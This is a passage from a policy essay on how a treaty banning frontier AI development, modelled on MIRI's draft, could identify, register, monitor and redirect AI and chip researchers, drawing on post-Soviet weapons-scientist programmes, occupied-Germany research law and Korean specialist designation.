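The Energy Department claimed that its programme had helped to create 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs. GAO reviewed 48 of the 50 projects behind this claim and could not confirm many of the jobs. The department relied on companies and institutes to report the numbers in good faith. One large American company calculated its number by dividing the money it spent at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of Russian engineers in its Moscow office.

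The Institute for Nuclear Research had reported 350 jobs, but when GAO visited, officials there could account for no more than 160 people, most of them part-time. Another project had supposedly created 510 jobs at the Kurchatov Institute and elsewhere, developing thorium fuel for nuclear reactors. More than 400 of those jobs depended on a separate Energy Department contract. The project had ended by the time of the audit, and no more than 12 people were still doing related work. Nearly a third of all the jobs the department counted were part-time, so the people who held them could have kept working at weapons institutes.

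The department accepted eight of GAO's 11 recommendations but rejected its call for a full reassessment of the programme, saying it had already done one. GAO replied that the earlier reviews had covered several programmes at once and were out of date.

Weiner (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, a study of four American programmes. She calculated that the United States spent more than $1.2 billion between 1991 and 2008 on keeping Soviet weapons expertise from spreading. Thousands of experts received temporary salaries, but few efforts to create jobs or convert institutes to civilian work succeeded. In her view, the job-creation efforts would have lagged even if Russia had cooperated fully and Congress had provided much more money, because the American departments defined the task and measured success in ways that suited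 their own needs.

The National Research Council had been much more favourable about the ISTC in 1996, partly because of timing. In October 1996 the director of one of Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories killed himself, leaving a note in which he gave shame as one of the reasons. His staff had not been paid for five months, and their salaries averaged about $30 a month even when they were paid. An ISTC grant could help people in that position a great deal, and Weiner agrees that American money kept some scientists and institutes going in the early 1990s. By 2007 the Russian economy had recovered, and a senior official at the country's atomic energy agency told GAO that its scientists no longer posed a proliferation risk.

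The assessments also used different tests. The ISTC gave many scientists peaceful work, but Weiner and GAO focused more on whether scientists moved permanently into other jobs, and few did. An AI redirection programme would have to do better at this, because its participants would need other work for as long as the ban lasted.

### The known cases of leakage

The programmes' supporters can point to how few leaks are known. Weiner (2009) wrote in *Looking out, looking in* that there had been almost no documented cases of former Soviet experts selling weapons knowledge, although people still worried about unreported cases.

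The case with the most public evidence involves Iran. In a November 2011 report on the country's suspected weapons work, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said it had "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a system for setting off explosives at many points at once (IAEA 2011). Such a system can compress a bomb's nuclear core evenly from all sides. According to one IAEA member state, the expert had spent much of his career on this technology in his home country's nuclear weapons programme. He was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, officially to help it make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds produced by explosions, and he also lectured on explosion physics.

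The IAEA did not name him, but Albright, Brannan and colleagues (2011), in *Iran's Work and Foreign Assistance on a Multipoint Initiation System*, identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for about three decades at Chelyabinsk-70, the laboratory James Baker visited in 1992. They wrote that Danilenko ran into money trouble after leaving and approached the Iranian embassy himself in 1995.

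Danilenko denied helping with a weapon and told RFE/RL that he had only taught Iranians how to make synthetic diamonds for grinding and polishing. Inter Press Service criticised the IAEA for accepting the claim that he had been a Soviet weapons specialist without independently checking his background. Gorwitz replied in *Vyacheslav Danilenko* that open publications showed Danilenko had worked on inward-moving explosions and ways of measuring them, both of which were vital to Soviet bombs.

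Both accounts could be largely true, because making diamonds and compressing a bomb core draw on much of the same knowledge. Chelyabinsk-70's scientific director had suggested explosive diamond-making to Baker as peaceful work for the laboratory's staff. If Danilenko had stayed and received a grant to do it, the grant would have maintained the skills that later caused alarm. But it would also have given him an income, and he might not have gone looking for one at an embassy.

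No American programme would have paid him in any case. He left Chelyabinsk-70 in 1989, before any of the programmes existed, and they covered only people whom the institutes still employed. His case is therefore little evidence of whether grants worked for their recipients. It suggests that a programme needs to find people who have already left, including those who left before anyone considered them a risk.

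Even if the IAEA's suspicions were right, the help did not give Iran a bomb. The agency concluded in its final assessment in 2015, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, that Iran's relevant activities had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain technical skills.

Other known incidents were offers that came to nothing, or teaching that was hard to classify. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. He reportedly received no reply. Parrish and Robinson (2000) thought the danger had shifted from emigration to training foreign students at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government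 closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The American programmes were poorly prepared for this kind of leakage because they tended to assume that a scientist would have to move abroad to pass on knowledge, as Weiner noted in The Diplomat, and paid too little attention to the internet or to conference talks in countries such as Iran.

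The small number of known cases is consistent with the programmes having worked, but also with few scientists having been likely to go even without them, either because Russia guarded them closely or because nobody wanted to hire them. Carrigan's finding that successful nuclear states rarely recruited foreigners for significant work and the silence from the Chinese embassy both support the second explanation. A third possibility is that more knowledge leaked than anyone noticed. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the main Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and nobody knew how many had gone to countries seeking biological weapons.

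If grants were the main reason scientists did not spread their expertise, there should have been many more leaks among those who never received one. In Ball and Gerber's survey, a quarter of the scientists without Western grants said they would consider moving to one of the four countries, but there is no sign that close to a quarter of such scientists left. Unless many departures went undetected, something other than grants kept most of them at home.

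### What it cost to change one person's mind

Up to April 2012 the ISTC spent about $11,600 on projects for each participant. If grants caused the survey's whole 13-point gap in willingness to work in one of the four countries, the ISTC spent roughly $89,000 for each person dissuaded ($11,600 divided by 0.13).

This figure is optimistic because some of the gap probably existed before anyone received a grant, some of the money went to people who knew nothing dangerous, and most of the people who said they would consider going would never have gone. The table adds adjustments for these problems one at a time. Apart from the 13-point gap, the percentages are illustrative, not estimates, although one half roughly matches Weiner's view of how much of the money missed its target.

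| Assumption, added to those above it | Cost per person dissuaded |
|---|---|
| Grants caused the whole 13-point gap | $89,000 |
| Grants caused only half of the gap | $178,000 |
| Only half of the money reached people with weapons skills | $357,000 |
| Only one in ten willing people would actually have gone | $3.6 million |

The $11,600 figure also excludes the ISTC's running costs and Russia's contributions, and it would be too low if any participants were counted twice. But the Western grants in the survey did not all come from the ISTC, and some may have been far smaller than its average. If these smaller grants had the same effect, the cost would be lower.

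Even $3.6 million might be a good price for keeping a capable bomb designer out of a hostile weapons programme, but not for a scientist whom no such programme wanted. The result depends most on how many willing scientists would have gone, and no study has measured that.

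## Deciding which AI researchers a ban must cover

Sharon Weiner estimated that at least half of the resources of the American programmes for weapons scientists went to people with no relevant skills. Those programmes began with a known set of institutes that had built weapons. A government enforcing an AI ban would have no such set to start from, and estimates of how many people the ban might need to cover range from under 150 to tens of millions.

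MIRI's draft agreement applies its verification measures to researchers who have previously worked on restricted topics and to those who now work in "adjacent areas". *Article IX*, a version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same two criteria. The criterion of past work has no time limit, so it would cover someone who left an AI company years before the ban, as Vyacheslav Danilenko had left Chelyabinsk-70 before any programme could reach him. The word "adjacent" is much harder to apply. An engineer who trains a model to read X-rays uses many of the same tools as one who trains a chatbot, and an official could read the word to include either a small part of the field or most of it.

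### From 150 people to tens of millions

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, offer five figures, each based on a different kind of evidence.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People whom one laboratory head would trust to develop a frontier model | Under 150 | His remark in a 2025 interview |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, rounded up |
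| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | None given |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About 1 million | Staff totals of ten companies |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Course enrolments and users of developer websites |

The smallest estimate comes from David Luan, head of Amazon's research laboratory for artificial general intelligence. In 2025 he told an interviewer that fewer than 150 people were skilled enough that he could give them an enormous computing budget and expect a frontier model. This is one employer's view of whom he would put in charge, and others might succeed if given the chance. Scher and colleagues give a somewhat higher estimate, that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds.

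One estimate of the total frontier staff starts from 2,708 names in companies' published contributor lists: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and 199, 177 and 168 for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Google's list supplies more than two-fifths of these names. The estimate then nearly doubles the total, mainly because Anthropic and xAI had not published enough to be counted. Contributor lists are a rough substitute for staff records, since they can include people who have left or who worked on a small part of a model, and they omit staff working on other projects.

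The companies have also grown quickly. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is more than the estimate for all the companies' technical staff. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, cites staff costs from the company's prospectus that imply the same number. OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. In 2025 both companies were still much smaller than Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*.

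These totals cover whole companies, including many employees who do no research. OpenAI's planned recruits, for example, included sales and product staff. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, also warns that its staff counts are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's figure includes support roles that Google may place outside its AI division. If, for illustration, half of Anthropic's staff and half of OpenAI's planned 8,000 were technical, the two companies would have about 6,650 technical employees. With Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies added, a current total above 10,000 technical employees would not be surprising.

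The estimate of 70,000 conference attendees gives some idea of the size of the research community, but a government could not use attendance to decide whom a ban must cover. The estimate may count someone who goes to three conferences three times. It also includes students and recruiters, and it may miss some of the people with the most sensitive knowledge, who work for companies that publish little and may have no reason to go.

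The hardware figure of 896,000 is too broad in a different way, because Scher and colleagues counted everyone who works at ten companies. Samsung and Huawei employ 471,000 of these people, and both companies make phones and many other products besides AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that only a few thousand researchers may be crucial to AI hardware, and they suggest that governments could save money by monitoring the manufacturers instead of individuals. A small group of rogue engineers could hardly build a chip factory alone.

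None of the five groups matches ML practitioners, the people who build or adapt machine-learning systems for a living. Some people estimate that there are hundreds of thousands of them, which is plausible but has little direct support. The nearest relevant count is of users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, which had 8 million in April 2025. If one in 20 of those users were practitioners, there would be 400,000, and if one in eight were, there would be a million. Many other practitioners may not use the site.

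American officials faced a similar range of estimates for Soviet nuclear workers in 1992, but they knew what skills the small core group had. People disagree about which AI skills are dangerous, and the number of researchers a ban must cover depends on who is right.

### Why a few thousand people might be enough

The main argument for covering few people is that inspectors can monitor chips instead. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and only a handful of companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors inside them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that the process requires. If inspectors know where the chips are and how they are used, a researcher who wants to break the law will have nowhere to train a large model.

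Access to chips also limits what researchers can learn. Aaron Scher, one of the draft's lead authors, explains in a follow-up paper on enforcement, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), that many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones, and that several of the most important past innovations gave different benefits at different scales. Someone with only a few chips may therefore be unable to tell whether a promising idea works. Frontier staff have seen the results of large experiments, including many failures that their employers never published. This experience is probably the closest thing in AI to a centrifuge technician's tacit knowledge, and only people who have worked with very large clusters have had much chance to acquire it.

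Covering fewer people would also avoid some of the waste that GAO found in the programmes for weapons scientists. Suppose a government monitored 70,000 conference attendees to reach 5,000 frontier staff. Even if all 5,000 attended, 93 per cent of the people monitored would not be frontier staff.

Most of those other people would probably obey the law anyway. Scher's estimate, which he calls informal and speculative, is that criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment would cut total frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. For 5,000 frontier staff, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people still at work. They would be scattered, in hiding and, if the chip controls held, without a large cluster. But the DeepSeek-V3 report lists only 199 authors, so 500 people would be a serious number if a government with secret data centres gathered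 them.

That possibility is a reason to cover more people than Luan's 150. His standard suits a company that is racing rivals and cannot afford to waste an expensive training run. A secret state project could accept more waste, take longer, and hire the deputies of the people on the list. The few thousand technical staff below the top level are the obvious source of replacements, and they have seen many of the same experiments.

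### Why it might not be enough

Much of the research that has improved AI needed very little equipment. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10^21 operations. MIRI's draft would let people keep clusters of up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities and carry out training runs of up to 10^22 operations without permission. About half of these innovations could therefore have come from equipment the ban would allow. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

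This is the best evidence for covering more people, because anyone at a university or small company could do such work. But it applies only to developing an idea, not to proving that the idea works in a frontier model. Scher notes that studies of automated AI research disagree about how much a shortage of chips would slow research overall.

Another argument for wide coverage is that newcomers can learn quickly. The technical reports on the Chinese models describe much of how their developers built them, and about 4.8 million people have taken Andrew Ng's introductory machine-learning course. The course teaches only basic skills, but the frontier companies' growth suggests that further training need not take long. OpenAI's plan required it to hire about 12 people a day, and most of the staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic must have joined within the past few years.

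However, those recruits learn beside experienced colleagues, using enormous computing clusters. An AI ban would close the projects where they learn, so few new experts might emerge, much as a weapons laboratory loses its skills if nobody trains a younger generation. If so, a government could begin with the people who have frontier experience now and expect the group to shrink as they retire or fall out of practice. A country that kept a secret project going would still be training newcomers, and another country's register would not include them.

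The most difficult case is an entirely new approach to AI. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with commonly available hardware might develop an alternative to today's deep learning. They point out that current AI systems need far more data than humans do to learn, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. Their draft allows the ban to extend to other fields that seem likely to lead to superintelligence, including brain-inspired AI and connectomics (the mapping of connections between neurons), which would bring in neuroscientists who have never trained a language model.

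A government seems to gain little by adding them all, because it would have many more names and no way of telling who was about to make the discovery. Scher expects rogue academics to make progress slowly, if at all, unless they make such a discovery. For them, another provision of the draft looks more useful than a list. It requires each country to set up a secure way for researchers to report accidental discoveries that fall under the ban. Researchers could use it even if nobody had thought to watch them.

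On balance, the evidence supports covering the technical staff of the frontier companies, people who left those jobs in recent years, and academics who have worked on large experiments or on the banned training methods. With chip researchers included, that is probably tens of thousands of people, which Scher also considers a reasonable overall estimate. This choice depends heavily on the chip controls working. If they failed, a larger list would be a poor substitute, because the government would have to watch millions of people without knowing what most of them were computing.

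### Who would lose their work

A ban would not affect the jobs of most ML practitioners, though a government might still want to keep in touch with many of them. Someone who builds a system to detect bank fraud or predict crop yields does application-specific work, which MIRI's draft permits, and could keep using existing general-purpose models. They might have to ask whether a new project was allowed, but they would not need a government to find them another career.

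Frontier companies could also continue to operate. Scher says OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, would have to stop research on frontier capabilities but could still run their existing models for customers. Employees who maintain the service, sell it or build products on it would still have work. The ban would most directly affect people who design new training methods, prepare data to make general-purpose models more capable, and carry out large training runs.

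Many of their colleagues might lose their jobs a little later. Investors funded these companies expecting better models, so the companies would probably shrink if those models became illegal. Salespeople who lost their jobs at Anthropic could claim ordinary unemployment support, but they would have little to offer a secret AI project. Including them in a redirection programme would inflate its numbers, just as payments to people without weapons experience inflated the American programme's.

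Chip researchers receive less attention in discussions of an AI ban, although the draft restricts their work too. Factories could keep making existing designs, so most of the million hardware employees would have secure jobs. The few thousand researchers working on the next generation of chips would not, and there might be nearly as many of them as displaced AI researchers. Some could move to other kinds of chip, which would be simple enough for designers. But some production lines make both phone processors and AI chips, so an engineer who improved the process for one might also improve it for the other.

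University researchers who study general-purpose training methods would also have to change subject, along with their doctoral students. Nobody seems to have counted them. Some might be able to continue under supervision, depending on which research the international body banned and which it only monitored.

Together, these groups come to very roughly 10,000 to 20,000 displaced people, with perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 at AI companies, several thousand in chip research, and an uncertain number at universities. The ISTC's early estimate of core weapons researchers and technicians in Russia was in the same range. A programme of that size is possible, since the ISTC reached a similar number within about four years of opening. However, the ISTC could rely on institute directors to say who worked for them and on a ministry to certify it. The AI companies also have good personnel records, but they may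 have opposed the ban, and their former employees could be anywhere.

### Research skill outside people's heads

Paying a bomb designer to do other work keeps other people from using the designer's skill, because nobody can copy the designer. AI researchers leave behind much more that others can use. Their published papers and code explain many of the methods, and a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, contain the result of the whole process. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using and modifying it even if everyone who trained it leaves the field.

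Governments could try to protect whatever remains secret, which might help an AI ban at first but could not sustain it. Scher suggests that if the leading companies stopped publishing and leaking their methods, outsiders would know only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. He doubts this would last long, because an algorithmic secret can be a small piece of knowledge and company security probably could not withstand a well-resourced state.

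AI systems that do research themselves are a more serious problem for controls on people. MIRI judged in its draft, more than a year ago, that existing models could probably do little of this alone. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the company's research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

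In November, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents had completed 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

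The 46 per cent applies only to tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it does not mean that agents do nearly half of all research at OpenAI. Even so, a secret project with such agents could manage with fewer people. It would have fewer specialists to recruit, fewer unexplained departures from other employers to hide, and fewer potential whistleblowers. Each remaining person would be more important to find and harder to notice. The uneven results suggest that a project could do without somebody to watch its training runs sooner than without the engineers who make large models run efficiently. A government that covered only well-known scientists would miss many of those engineers.

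AI models can also complete increasingly long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by the evaluation organisation METR, measured task length by how long a skilled human would take. The length of task that public models complete half the time had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks. An AI ban is meant to stop this growth by preventing the training of better models, but it would leave the existing ones in place. A ban signed in 2027 would therefore leave behind models with more research skill than one signed in 2026, however carefully it treated the researchers.

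At OpenAI, people still chose which tasks were worth doing, which is a different skill from carrying them out. Luan's 150 matter because they have this skill, and he would trust them to spend a huge computing budget well. But OpenAI is aiming to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. If such a system could choose experiments as well as Luan's candidates, this group, the smallest and easiest to monitor, could lose its special importance before the engineers below it do. Controls that assume good research judgement will stay rare would therefore be risky.

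Scher wrote in June 2026 that people remained important in AI research, though he expected AI systems to take over much more of it within several years. Until then, agents can finish many separate tasks, but a project as a whole still depends on people, so a secret project that could not recruit any would have trouble making progress. The protection this offers depends on who can direct the agents. If directing them takes years of frontier experience, a secret project would still have to recruit from a few thousand people. If an ordinary ML practitioner can do it with a good model, the pool might grow to hundreds of thousands, far more than any government could usefully interview.

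According to Scher, as long as AI research needs both human experts and chips, a government can stop a project by denying it either one. If AI systems become able to do the research, a project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Models are trivial to copy and harder to detect than people, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. However, monitoring models raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

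AI companies could check their customers' requests for restricted research, as many already do for other prohibited uses. Scher thinks adding another prohibited use would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the checks covered every relevant chip would be very difficult. Another option is to let chips run only approved models. A third, for models trained after the ban, is to limit computer code to 5 per cent of the training data and reject any model that scores too well on tests of AI research. These tests cannot yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and none of the restrictions would stop someone from running a copy of an existing model on a cluster that inspectors had not found.

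A redirection programme would still be worth having while secret projects need human experts, but it should be ready to revise the list of people it covers. As models take over more of the research, a government would have more reason to know who can copy a company's model weights or start running an undeclared cluster. Many of those people are security engineers and data centre technicians, who seldom write papers or attend research conferences.

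## Registering researchers and checking what they do

After a government decides whom an AI ban covers, it has to find out what those people are doing, and Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty sets out how it could. The article never mentions a registry, but officials would need one in practice, because they cannot monitor someone's employment without recording who the person is. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no rules for keeping a list of people, but it is much more exact about chips. Each country would have to submit a register of its large computing clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days.

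### What Article IX would set up

Each country would create a national agency, or empower an existing one, to keep in touch with researchers and organisations working close to restricted research and tell them what the ban forbids. Scher and colleagues compare this to the work of the US agency that decides which information counts as a nuclear secret. Private companies can create such secrets by accident, and an AI researcher could also break a research ban by accident, particularly since the international body could change the ban's limits.

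The agency would also impose penalties, which should be proportionate but severe enough to deter people. The draft does not specify any sentences, but its notes mention the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and a footnote suggests that countries might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The agency's remaining task is to run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Suppose a researcher trying to improve a medical model finds a much cheaper way to train any model. The researcher could report it, and the agency would inform the international body and try to stop the method from spreading. Article IX does not exempt people who report themselves from the penalties. It probably should, because otherwise many would delete their results and say nothing.

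A government that was secretly breaking the ban would hardly report itself, so the draft adds international checks. It lists these as options:

- interviews with people who have done restricted research or now work close to it
- monitoring of the same people's employment
- auditors inside selected organisations, such as former AI companies and projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research.

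Under the November 2025 paper's proposal, the United States and China would conduct the interviews and supply the auditors. The researcher's own government may oversee an interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect a Chinese engineer from an American interviewer's threats, but nobody working on a secret Chinese project would admit it in front of a Chinese official. The interviews therefore look more useful for catching violations by private actors than by governments.

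In the book's version, *Article IX* assigns the interviews and audits to a new treaty agency and also provides for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts", a word the November paper leaves out. An official can confirm that someone works at a hospital in Lyon by checking a tax record once a year, but would need travel records or something more intrusive to find out where that person is.

The book's version would also produce a longer list. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November paper restricts new training methods only if they would bring a large advance or a dramatic saving in computation. Both versions also call for monitoring people in "adjacent areas", and a broader ban has more such areas.

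Under one check in the November paper, inspectors would confirm that training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations used only approved methods. This check does not depend on a list of people. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research, even if everyone on the registry appeared to be working on something else. This is better evidence than a gap in an employment record, though the check covers only the runs that inspectors see.

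### Protecting the people who report violations

Article X would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials. It would also protect relatives and close associates whom the report puts at risk. Governments would have to prevent dismissal, blacklisting, imprisonment and other retaliation. Companies could not use non-disclosure agreements to stop a report. People could report anonymously, and countries in the agreement would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel.

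Scher and colleagues included these terms because international nuclear safeguards do not protect informants from government retaliation. As a precedent for asylum, they cite a 1992 US law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. They also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their countries.

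Whistleblowers could be the most valuable part of the system, because people inside a secret project know what it is doing. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 100 people would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure within the year (1 − 0.98^100), while one with ten people would have an 18 per cent chance. Real chances would not be independent, because colleagues influence each other, but the people running a secret project would still have a strong reason to replace staff with AI agents.

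A whistleblower's report might also not lead to an inspection. Under the November paper, inspectors can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the agreement's Executive Council approves by consensus. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The book's version requires only a majority of a 15-member council, which gives a whistleblower in either country more reason to risk making a report.

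### People or organisations

The closest precedent for registering researchers under a ban comes from occupied Germany. In April 1946 the American, British, French and Soviet commanders signed the Control Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (Law No. 25). It prohibited applied research in fields such as nuclear physics and rocket propulsion, and required written permission for applied research in certain other fields. Fundamental research remained legal unless it was mainly military or needed installations valuable for military work. MIRI's draft similarly separates banned research from supervised research, and it also relies on controlling large facilities.

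Law No. 25 worked mainly through organisations. Only establishments, such as universities and companies, were allowed to do research, and each needed authorisation from the local zone commander. Each had to submit technical reports every four months, with enough data for a competent outsider to verify the results, and an annual report in plain language. The Control Council also required all research and technical staff to register. Anyone who broke the law could go to prison, and in serious cases the court could impose hard labour for life or the death penalty. The heads of each establishment and its units were responsible for compliance, so they had good reason to know what their staff were doing.

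This approach would suit laboratories that continue to do AI research under a ban. Officials could register the laboratory, question its director, and leave most of its staff alone. But the German rules covered only people who worked at a research establishment, so a rocket engineer who became a schoolteacher would not have had to register. After an AI ban, a government would especially need to find former frontier staff who had left research. It would have to list them individually, while organisations could report on most of the others.

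### Who decides that someone belongs on the list

South Korea has a working system for designating individual specialists. The *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022) protects technologies in strategic industries, including semiconductors, displays, batteries and biotechnology. A company that holds a protected technology can ask the trade minister to designate the employees who handle it, and the minister decides after a committee considers the request. The company can then offer these employees contracts that restrict moves to foreign competitors for a set period. In return, the government can subsidise measures that encourage them to stay and develop their careers in Korea.

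The *Enforcement Decree of the Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022) requires the company to submit each person's name, date of birth, career and education, the reasons for the designation, and how long it should last. The article on designation does not require the employee's consent. The law has since changed, and the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024) lists a December 2024 version, but a Korean legal analysis published in 2026 still describes the same contracts and access to travel records.

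A Korean chipmaker has a reason to name its best engineers because it wants to keep them. An AI company under a ban would have much less reason to cooperate, especially if it had opposed the ban. Researchers' own declarations would not be reliable either. GAO found that officials could not verify many scientists' claims of weapons experience when those claims brought American money. If registering brought only interviews and restrictions, AI researchers would be tempted to leave out relevant experience.

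The best starting point for a register of AI researchers would be records that companies created for other reasons, such as payrolls and logs of who could use the largest clusters. Officials could show each person their proposed entry and let them correct it. People who left before the logs began would still need to declare their own past work. Under Control Council Law No. 25, past work on weapons was not, by itself, grounds for dismissal or punishment. Without a similar promise, few people would volunteer that they had once improved a frontier model.

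Under American rules on dangerous pathogens, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, a laboratory registers with the government and names the people who need access, and the FBI checks each of them before they may handle the material. The government can work from a short list because people have to enter a registered laboratory to get the pathogens, whereas AI researchers can take much of their knowledge home.

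### Who may see it, and how a name comes off

South Korea lets employers see some of the state's information about designated specialists. A company can ask the trade minister for an employee's immigration records if the employee consents, if there is serious concern that a technology will leak abroad, or if there is substantial reason to suspect a breach of contract or another prohibited act. The minister gets the records from the justice ministry. *경제안보 관련 법률들의 헌법적 근거와 한계* (2026), the Korean legal analysis, warns that officials must handle such requests carefully to avoid infringing the freedom to leave the country. For AI researchers, there seems little reason to give employers this access, and a former employer could use it to discourage people from joining a legitimate competitor.

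Governments also tend to find new uses for information they collect. German research establishments in the American zone submitted reports to the military authorities to help them control research. According to the CIA's *Research Establishments*, the agency's library held a complete set from 1946 to 1948 and would lend it out. The United States was recruiting German rocket engineers after the war. Recruiters may or may not have used these reports, but records of what a laboratory can do are useful to anyone who wants to hire its staff.

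MIRI's draft has a serious weakness in how it handles researchers' personal information. Under Article IX, reports to the Executive Council should keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. But Article X requires the international technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, including any registers, and forbids it to filter or withhold information from them. A researcher in Paris or Seoul who gave an honest interview would therefore be revealing their skills to the two governments best able to run a secret project. It would be safer to keep personal entries in the researcher's own country and let foreign inspectors check a sample.

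The precedents are less helpful on how to remove people from a register. A Korean application must state how long the designation will last, which is a useful limit. The *Enforcement Decree of the Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* also lets a company ask the minister to cancel the designation of a technology, for example because it has leaked or become outdated. But the article on designating people gives specialists no way to request removal. Law No. 25 tied registration to employment, but its text does not specify what happened to an entry when someone left.

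American clearance to handle dangerous pathogens lasts no more than three years, and a laboratory must tell the government when a person's access ends. An AI registry could copy the three-year limit and require the agency to justify each renewal. But the registry could not just remove people when they changed jobs, because they would still know what they had learned. A successful ban would keep that knowledge current for longer than usual by slowing progress in the field. Someone who stopped work on the day the ban was signed might still know methods close to the best available five years later, though probably with less practical skill.

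### Why most alarms on a long list would be false

Suppose a government registers 300,000 people, roughly the number it might need if it included most ML practitioners, and 100 of them are secretly doing restricted research. Officials look for warning signs such as unexplained absences from work or large purchases of computing time. Suppose their method flags 95 per cent of violators and 1 per cent of everyone else.

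They would catch 95 violators but also flag 1 per cent of the other 299,900 people, or 2,999. Only 95 of the 3,094 people flagged, about 3 per cent, would be violators. The table shows the same calculation for shorter lists with the same number of violators.

| People registered | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 95 | 2,999 | 3% |
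| 30,000 | 95 | 299 | 24% |
| 5,000 | 95 | 49 | 66% |

The method is equally accurate in each row. The results differ because a longer list contains more innocent people for it to misjudge.

Nobody has measured how well such a method would work, and the assumed error rates are optimistic. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent people on the longest list instead of 1 per cent, it would raise almost 15,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 159 would be correct. The number of violators is also a guess, although it fits Scher's estimate of how much frontier research would continue.

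The table's figures for the short list rest on the favorable assumption that all 100 violators are on it. If 40 of them were unregistered outsiders, officials would catch 57 of the 60 on the list and miss 43 in total. With the long list they would miss only five. A government whose only aim was to miss as few violators as possible would still choose the long list, but it would have to investigate about 3,000 innocent people.

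It would also have to keep doing so. If officials ran the check every year and their mistakes were independent from year to year, they would falsely flag nearly 10 per cent of innocent people at least once within a decade. On the longest list, that is almost 29,000 people. In reality the same people would probably attract suspicion repeatedly, for instance because they work alone or travel often, so the harm would fall on fewer people but affect each of them more.

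A further check on everyone flagged would help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to the earlier ones, about 90 violators and 30 innocent people would still be flagged, so three-quarters of the flags would be right. But checks are rarely that independent. For example, a researcher who was away for a long time because of an illness they did not want to discuss could look suspicious in the employment records, and would probably also seem evasive in an interview.

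A flag should therefore lead first to a simple, private check, such as a phone call or a request for a payslip. Even on the list of 5,000, a third of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong, so a flag alone could not justify suspending anyone from a job.

### How a registry could fail

The people it is most important to catch would be the best able to evade a registry. A government running a secret project could give its researchers false jobs and vouch for them when foreign inspectors asked. A private violator could keep a genuine job and do restricted research in the evenings. The ISTC had much the same problem, because it could not see what scientists did on the days it did not pay them for.

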